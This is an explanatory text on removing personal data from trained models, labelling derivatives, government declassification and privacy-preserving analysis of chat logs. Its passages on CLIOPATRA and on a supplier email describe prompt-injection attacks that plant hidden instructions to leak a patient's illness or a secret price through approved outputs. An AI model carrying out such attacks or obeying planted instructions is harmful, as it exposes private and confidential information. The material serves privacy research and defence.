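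In draft guidelines on collecting web pages for AI training, the EDPB (2026) acknowledges that nobody can currently delete personal data from a trained model easily. For sensitive data such as health information, the draft tells developers to keep it out of the training set as far as possible, delete what they find, and filter the model's outputs. If unlearning methods eventually guarantee deletion, they may become an alternative to filters or retraining. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour but argues that the EDPB hasn't always adjusted its requirements to match.

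Dora's company couldn't expect much leniency. The draft's allowance for sensitive data covers data that a developer collects incidentally from web pages and can't easily detect. The company chose to train on its own customers' emails, and could have searched them for medical details first.

### Copyright: opposite rulings in London and Munich

Under copyright law, which is separate from data protection, the question is whether the weights contain a copy of someone's expression, such as a photograph or a song lyric. Copyright doesn't protect facts, but a model that gets Dora's illness slightly wrong may still be producing personal data about her. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain copies.

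The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy of the work. Training on Getty's photographs had altered the model's weights, but in the judge's view the weights stored learned patterns, not the photographs. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

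The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over its models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It noted that the model gave the words of the memorised lyrics very high probabilities, "often close to 100%" (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*).

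OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception can cover copying to assemble a training set, but didn't extend it to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there doesn't contribute to the analysis. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* adds that the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

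The same Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs. It compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts the London ruling. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in the model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The judgment is not yet enforceable, so Suno doesn't have to comply for now, as JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* explains.

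The courts disagree partly because they had different evidence and applied different statutes. In Munich, users could obtain the works with fairly simple prompts, whereas the London court found that Stable Diffusion didn't store the photographs. But the courts also seem to disagree on principle, since the Munich court was willing to call a set of probabilities a copy.

The EU's highest court may not settle this soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the court's adviser Szpunar recommends rejecting the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He discusses the trained model in a part of his opinion that he labels hypothetical (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).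 His opinion doesn't bind the court.

### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models. It did so without deciding whether the weights contain the data, treating the model as something the company gained by breaking the law.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they agreed, although the feature was on by default for most of them. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them. It used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It also agreed to delete two kinds of derivative, the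 face embeddings it had made without consent and the models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

The FTC reached similar settlements with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data in 2022, and with Amazon's doorbell company Ring in 2023. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Because these companies settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC could have forced the deletion. Their specialised models were also far cheaper to replace than a large language model. The remedy depends on misconduct, so it wouldn't help someone who validly agreed to the training and later changed their mind.

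### Retraining, shards and adapters

The surest way to remove Dora's email is to discard the model and train a new one without it. Other methods aim for the same result at lower cost. If A(D) is the model that a training procedure produces from dataset D, and d is the deleted item, a method U achieves *exact unlearning* if

Pr[U(A(D), D, d) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D \ {d}) ∈ S]

for every set of possible models S. In other words, nobody could tell from the result whether the company had ever trained on the email. But the email's closure has to go too. If the training data include a summary of Dora's email, retraining without the email alone can teach the new model about her illness again. Engineers also have to start from a base model that never saw it.

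*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) introduced a cheaper exact method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the training data into separate groups called shards.
2. They train one model on each shard, without letting the models share anything they have learned.
3. Within each shard, they add the data in stages, called slices, and save a copy of the model after each stage.
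4. To answer a question, the software runs all the models and combines their outputs.
5. To delete an item, engineers go back to the copy saved before the item's slice and repeat the training from there without it.

Suppose training on all the emails takes 1,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. With 20 equal shards, retraining on one shard takes 50 GPU-hours. If each shard has ten slices and each stage takes equally long, deleting an email from a random slice requires repeating 5.5 stages on average, or 27.5 GPU-hours.

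The savings shrink when many people ask for deletion at once. If k deleted items fall randomly among s shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

s(1 − (1 − 1/s)^k).

Without slices, the costs for 20 shards are:

| Items deleted together | Shards to retrain, on average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 401 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 923 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 994 |

With 100 deletions, the company might as well retrain everything. It can reduce the retraining by putting each customer's emails in one shard, so that Dora's request affects only that shard. This works less well for the offer price, which 30 people may have mentioned in their own emails.

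Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers. These were classification tasks, where the models' answers can be combined by a vote. Running 20 language models for every question would take a lot of computing power, and each would have been trained on only a twentieth of the emails.

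Separate adapters avoid some of that expense. If engineers trained one adapter on the customer emails and left the base model unchanged, deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from them. But this also removes what it learned from the other customers' emails, so the company has to train a new adapter without Dora's. Engineers sometimes merge an adapter into the base model's weights to make the model run faster. If they did, they have to delete the merged copy as well. They also have to deal with any smaller model they distilled while the adapter was switched on.

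### Approximate unlearning

When retraining costs too much, engineers can try to adjust the existing weights instead. Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce the loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. A common form of approximate unlearning does the reverse for the deleted texts while continuing to train normally on texts the model should retain:

θ ← θ + η∇L(deleted) − ηλ∇L(retained).

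Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the size of each step, and λ sets the weight given to the retained texts. The model may lose its ability to write sensible text if λ is too small, or keep the deleted material if λ is too large. Other methods disrupt the model's activations when the deleted topic comes up.

In principle, engineers could require the probability of any outcome from the adjusted model to be within a factor of e^ε of its probability under a model trained without the data, as in differential privacy. Such guarantees exist mainly for simple models. For large language models, researchers usually have to test whether unlearning worked.

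*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for removing either news articles or the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion parameters. Most methods stopped the models from repeating the texts and, to varying degrees, from answering questions about them. But only one avoided a severe privacy leak in a membership inference test. A method can fail this test by leaving the deleted text too probable, or by making it so improbable that it stands out from texts that were never in the training data. If the model assigns Dora's email a far lower probability than any other complaint, that suggests someone tried to remove it.

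The methods often made the models worse at other tasks too, and worked poorly when deletion requests were repeated. This is a serious problem for a company that has to respond to such requests every month.

### How often the information comes back

A model can stop answering questions about a fact while its weights still contain the fact. Researchers therefore test whether further changes to an unlearned model bring the information back.

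In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger split the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two independent groups, so that learning one should not teach the model the other. They trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. When the facts came from the model's initial training, it recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the second group, evidently because most of the information was still in the weights.

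In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. They tested the unlearning of hazardous biology knowledge, a broad subject that appears in many training texts, so the result may not apply to unlearning a single email.

Compressing a model can restore deleted information without further training. Companies often *quantise* models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after they were quantised to 4 bits per weight.

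This happens because these methods change the weights only slightly. Suppose a weight was 0.32 before unlearning and 0.34 afterwards, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so compression cancels the change. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original.

Carla can't retrain or compress the company's model by chatting with it, so these weaknesses matter most when someone obtains the weights. But the company's own engineers may fine-tune the model on new emails or compress it to save money, which could accidentally restore deleted information. A company that relies on approximate unlearning should repeat its deletion tests after every such change, on the version that employees use.

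Leaving data out of training is much more reliable than trying to remove it afterward. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material. They could still use the information when someone put it in their context, so filtering the training data doesn't replace permission checks on search.

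There may be a compromise between full retraining and unlearning alone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first unlearns the material, then adds noise to a copy of the model's weights and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. The copy learns the behavior the unlearned model still shows, but much less of what that model only suppresses. On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, the method was as robust as retraining without the data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. That reduction is modest for a company that has to repeat the process for every deletion.

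### Output filters and data already used in training

An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answer and blocks Dora's name or a mention of her illness. Engineers can install it within hours without affecting the model's other abilities, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The filter may miss a paraphrase, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

How much a filter helps legally depends on the rule. The EDPB includes filters among the measures it expects for sensitive data in models trained on web pages. But a filter can't make a model anonymous under the EDPB's test if someone with direct access to the model could still extract the data. It also wouldn't satisfy an order like the one against Suno, which prohibits storing the songs in the model.

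AI providers have generally promised to keep withdrawn data out of future training, but not to remove it from existing models. When Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it told them it would leave deleted chats out of future training. If users later withdrew permission, their earlier chats could still be part of training runs already under way and models already trained. OpenAI likewise tells ChatGPT users who opt out that it won't train on their new conversations. It has also warned in its privacy policy that it may be unable to correct inaccurate personal information in its models, in which case people can ask it to remove the information from ChatGPT's output.

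The 30-day deletion periods for chats don't apply to what a model has already learned from those chats. The information may remain in the model until the provider retires it, and may persist longer if the provider trains a successor on the old model's answers.

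## Lowering or changing a label after a derivative exists

A source's label can also change without the source being moved. On the day the company announces the merger, it publishes the memo. Ana's month-old summary, which covers both the memo and the price list, is still labelled Highly Confidential. Whether that label changes depends on how the software stored it.

### Fixed and recomputed labels

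Software can give a derivative a *fixed* label, copied at creation and kept until someone changes it. Copilot writes one into each new file. Software can instead store only the list of sources and work out a *recomputed* label whenever someone opens the derivative. Collaborative Memory does something similar when it checks a note's sources against current permissions at each search.

On announcement day, the recomputed label of Ana's summary falls from Highly Confidential to

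(Public, everyone) ⊔ (Internal, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) = (Internal, {Ana, Ben, Carla}).

Carla can now read the summary, but outsiders can't, because it may contain prices from the price list. A fixed label would keep Carla out until someone remembered to change it.

Recomputing labels makes gaps in lineage more dangerous. Suppose a summary draws on a secret memo and a restricted price list, but its lineage record lists only the memo. While the memo is secret, its label also protects the prices in the summary. If the memo is later made public, the software finds no restricted source and opens the summary to everyone.

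The record also has to identify the exact version of each source. If the company publishes the memo with the timetable blacked out, the published version is a new item, and the summary still derives from the full memo.

A reviewer may also have raised the summary's label because the sources revealed more together than separately. Recomputing the label would erase that decision unless the software stores the raised label as a minimum and includes it in the join.

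### When a source becomes more sensitive

Suppose the company discovers that the price list should have been Highly Confidential, and restricts it to Ana and Ben. Carla already has an Internal summary of the list. She has emailed it to two colleagues, and one of them has pasted a paragraph from it into a presentation.

With recomputed labels, Carla will be denied access the next time she tries to open the summary. With fixed labels, the software has to find everything derived directly or indirectly from the price list and rewrite each label. Neither method restricts access to the pasted paragraph if the lineage record doesn't include it, and Carla may remember the prices anyway.

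A cautious company could let software raise labels automatically but require a person to confirm each reduction. A wrongly raised label causes inconvenience until someone corrects it, but nobody can reliably take back a summary after unauthorized people have read it. When confirmations fall behind, however, labels drift upward because increases still take effect while reductions wait.

US government rules make it hard to restore secrecy after an official release. Under the Obama administration's order, the agency head must personally approve the reclassification in writing, based on a document-by-document finding that it is needed to prevent significant damage to national security. The agency must also be reasonably able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. An agency would struggle to meet that condition if AI developers had already trained models on the document.

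A leak doesn't lower a label either. Under the order, unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify the same or similar information, so a cable classified Secret keeps that label after a newspaper prints it.

### Who may declassify in the US government

Part 3 of the order gives the power to declassify or downgrade information to four kinds of official:

- the official who originally classified it, if they still hold the same position and have classification authority
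- that official's current successor, if the successor has classification authority
- a supervisor of either one, if the supervisor has classification authority
- anyone to whom the agency has delegated declassification authority in writing.

An analyst who summarises secret cables can apply their markings to a briefing but can't declassify the cables' content without separate authority. If the cables came from several agencies, each agency may have to review its own information.

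Under the order, a derivative keeps the longest classification period among its sources, which applies the strictest-label rule to dates. If a briefing draws on three cables whose classification expires in 2031, 2038 and 2046, it stays classified until 2046, because it may contain information from the third cable.

If an official declassifies the 2046 cable early, the date printed on the briefing stays the same. The briefing must list its sources, so a holder can check whether they are still classified. But the order's sections on derivative classification and declassification authority don't require anyone to find and notify the briefing's holders. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the directive that implements the order, contains more detailed guidance for agencies on downgrading and declassification.

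Records of permanent historical value are normally declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can obtain exemptions. ISOO (2025) explains that an agency can also get approval to write an exemption into its classification guide, the document that tells staff how to mark particular information. A new record can then be classified for up to 50 years from the start. If even one of the 20 cables behind a briefing had that longer period, the briefing would inherit it.

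When files are kept together as a block, the order also delays their automatic declassification until 25 years after the date of the newest record. If an agency treated an entire AI memory store as one block, adding a note every week would postpone automatic declassification indefinitely.

### Giving a reason in office software

Commercial labelling software usually requires much less. Microsoft 365 administrators can require users to give a reason before removing a label or choosing a lower one. Users can select a standard reason, such as the previous label no longer applying, or type their own. The software logs the reason, but no second person has to approve it. Google Drive administrators can instead prevent users from changing a label that an automatic rule applied.

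A logged reason helps an auditor find Ana's decision later, but it doesn't show that she checked whether the summary also used the price list. A better prompt would show her every source with its current label before she decided.

### Declassifying the derivative itself

A derivative can reveal less than its sources. Suppose Ana wants to tell Carla, before the announcement, "Please don't change list prices until November." The assistant wrote that sentence from the memo, so the join makes it Highly Confidential, even though it doesn't give the offer price or mention a merger. The company may decide to release the sentence and keep the memo secret.

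The computer scientists Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sort the rules for such releases along four dimensions. For Ana's sentence, a company might answer them like this:

- *What* may the company release? The month, but not the reason for the delay.
- *Who* may release it? The memo's owner, but not the assistant.
- *Where* may the release happen? Only in the company's review tool, and only from Highly Confidential to Internal.
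- *When* may it happen? After the directors have approved the offer.

A rule that covers only one dimension, such as who may release material, leaves gaps. If the owner may release anything at any time, a careless click can disclose the whole memo.

Untrusted input must not be able to influence the release either, a requirement that Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers called *robust declassification*. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 50 employees. An attacker who can replace 49 of the records with salaries they have chosen can multiply the published average by 50, subtract the 49 fake salaries and get the remaining person's salary, even though the company published only the statistic it had approved.

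The same can happen to Ana's sentence. A supplier's email might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to choose the month according to the offer price. The reviewer would then approve a month that looks ordinary but encodes part of the secret.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can catch disclosures that no label describes. If a derived sentence said "until the 14th", a reviewer who knew the source memo might notice that it gave away the signing date. Reviewers need permission to read the sources to do this, so the people best placed to judge a release may be few and busy.

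The software should release exactly the text that the reviewer approved. If a model can rewrite it afterwards, for instance to make it friendlier, the approval no longer covers what Carla receives. Even with this rule, a reviewer can't be expected to recognise information that an attacker has disguised as something harmless.

### Limited answers

Another approach is to allow only very short answers, such as yes or no. FIDES can record in a label that an answer has only two possible values, but a series of such answers can still reveal a long secret.

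A five-digit door code has 100,000 possibilities. Someone can find it by asking whether it is below 50,000, then halving the remaining range with each new question. Seventeen yes-or-no answers always identify the code, because they can distinguish 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possibilities, while 16 can distinguish only 65,536.

Refusals can make this faster. If an attacker can arrange questions so that the assistant answers "yes", "no" or "I can't say" depending on the code, 11 answers may be enough, because they can distinguish up to 3¹¹ = 177,147 codes.

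A company could limit the number of answers about each secret. But if Carla knows the offer is one of 20 whole-dollar prices, three yes-or-no answers can still narrow it to at most three. The limit would also have to cover all users and sessions together, because Carla and a colleague could otherwise split the questions between them. Fixing the permitted questions in advance is safer, but it doesn't help when one answer reveals the secret, as with "Is the company planning a merger?"

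### Clio and the privacy of large groups

Releasing only statements about many records seems more promising. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies the use of its assistant, Claude, without staff reading the conversations. Clio has four layers of protection:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
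3. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. An AI auditor scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy and removes those that contain private information.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the group descriptions. In a separate test, it was right on 98% of 1,237 examples. Tamkin and colleagues don't offer a mathematical guarantee because they consider one difficult to apply to rich written descriptions.

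Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio in much the same way as the salary example. They added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real chats from a public dataset, then tried to learn each invented patient's illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and that Clio discarded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The attack had three steps:

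1. The attacker wrote a chat that resembled the patient's and contained hidden instructions to include the patient's illness in the group description.
2. The attacker submitted it 49 times.
3. If Clio put the patient's chat in the same group, the group reached 50 and Clio published a description of it. The attacker then looked for the illness there.

With Claude models running the copy, the best version of the attack identified the illness for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone. When the attacker answered only if a description matched the patient and named an illness, it answered for 17% of patients and was always right. With 100,000 other chats and five known symptoms, it still answered correctly for 2%.

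Across four families of models, the AI auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms and illnesses were generic. But the attacker had found each patient's description by combining age, gender and known symptoms. The researchers also disguised some descriptions as requests for a paper on the link between Covid-19 and the patient's illness, which a human reviewer would probably approve.

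### Anthropic's audit and the dispute over planted chats

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only aggregated results, which Anthropic then published.

Before publication, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

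The Imperial researchers worked from finished results, so they couldn't test an attack in which someone plants conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it selects conversations at random and publishes the sampling period only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and have a reason to plant conversations.

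Random selection makes an attack on a particular person unlikely to work. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample on average, and the patient's own chat has only a 0.1% chance of being included. The protection depends on the sampling rate and the attacker's resources, so Clio can't guarantee that no user is exposed.

### Urania and differentially private aggregation

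Differential privacy does provide a mathematical limit on what the results reveal about any one record. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the same task. It adds noise to the centres of the groups and to the number of conversations in each. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

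The noise removes many topics. The table shows the share of topics from a simplified version of Clio that also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Each total ε includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for creating the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even ε = 5 is a fairly loose guarantee. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a given conversation was in the data could become 89% confident, because the odds can rise by a factor of up to 148. Descriptions also become vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania put the chat under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

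In their own leakage test, Liu and colleagues used a simple detector to check whether one sensitive conversation was among about 100. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. This is weak evidence that Urania leaks less, because the detector did little better than guessing against either system.

Annamalai and colleagues' stronger attack shows a clearer difference between Clio and Urania. Against Clio, every illness the attacker named was correct. Against a version of Urania with ε = 25, only 15% to 51% were correct, depending on the model, because noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Kairouz is also an author of *Urania*, but the results reflect poorly on both systems.

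Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, so it weakens when one person has several about the same subject, as it does when a price is mentioned in many emails. Ten chats about an illness at ε = 5 have a combined bound of ε = 50. Google has nevertheless applied the method to real users' requests for AI images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes.

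Newer designs lose less information by tailoring the released data to questions chosen in advance. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from a list of questions, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Their system sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, then releases an artificial table with similar overall statistics. On public chats, answers based on this table were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those based on the strongest earlier privacy-preserving method. The table is less useful for discovering things analysts hadn't thought to ask about.

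None of these systems would reliably protect the merger. If 30 people on the deal team each have ten conversations about it, the resulting group of 300 conversations exceeds a minimum of 50, and a description such as "preparing to acquire a competitor" exposes no individual. Anthropic counts revealing an identifiable company's secret plans as a harm, but a minimum group size does little to prevent it when many employees discuss the same plan.

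### AI in government declassification review

Governments need help with declassification because their electronic records are growing faster than people can review them. The State Department (2024) called manual review of its diplomatic cables unsustainable and expected similar problems with classified emails. Lauren Harper calls the US declassification system "broken" in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

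In a three-month pilot that began in 2022, the department trained a model on human reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. The model sorted cables into those the department could release, those it had to protect and those the model couldn't classify confidently, according to the American Historical Association. People still had to review the uncertain ones.

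The department used more than 300,000 cables for training and testing. Its staff reported in FedScoop that the model matched earlier human decisions more than 97% of the time and could cut manual work by over 65%. A later account, FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, reported a 97% to 99% match rate for the 1997 group of more than 78,000 cables and a reduction of at least 60% in staff hours.

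A mismatch rate of 1% to 3% would amount to roughly 780 to 2,340 cables if it applied to the whole group. The harm depends on the type of error, since wrongly releasing a cable can expose an informant, while wrongly withholding one delays historians. A high match rate can also hide poor performance on the cables that need protection. If only 2% of cables needed it, a program that released everything would match the reviewers 98% of the time. The reviewers' decisions may also be wrong, so a program could match them and still be inaccurate.

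Other parts of the government have since adopted AI for this work. In 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said that AI could scan sensitive documents before possible declassification and had sped up the release of files on President Kennedy's assassination (Associated Press' *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*). The Public Interest Declassification Board also made AI-assisted declassification a main focus that year.

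A model like the State Department's is a derivative. The department trained it on cables classified Confidential and Secret, so under the strictest-label rule the model stays Secret as long as any of its Secret training cables does, even if most of the cables are released.
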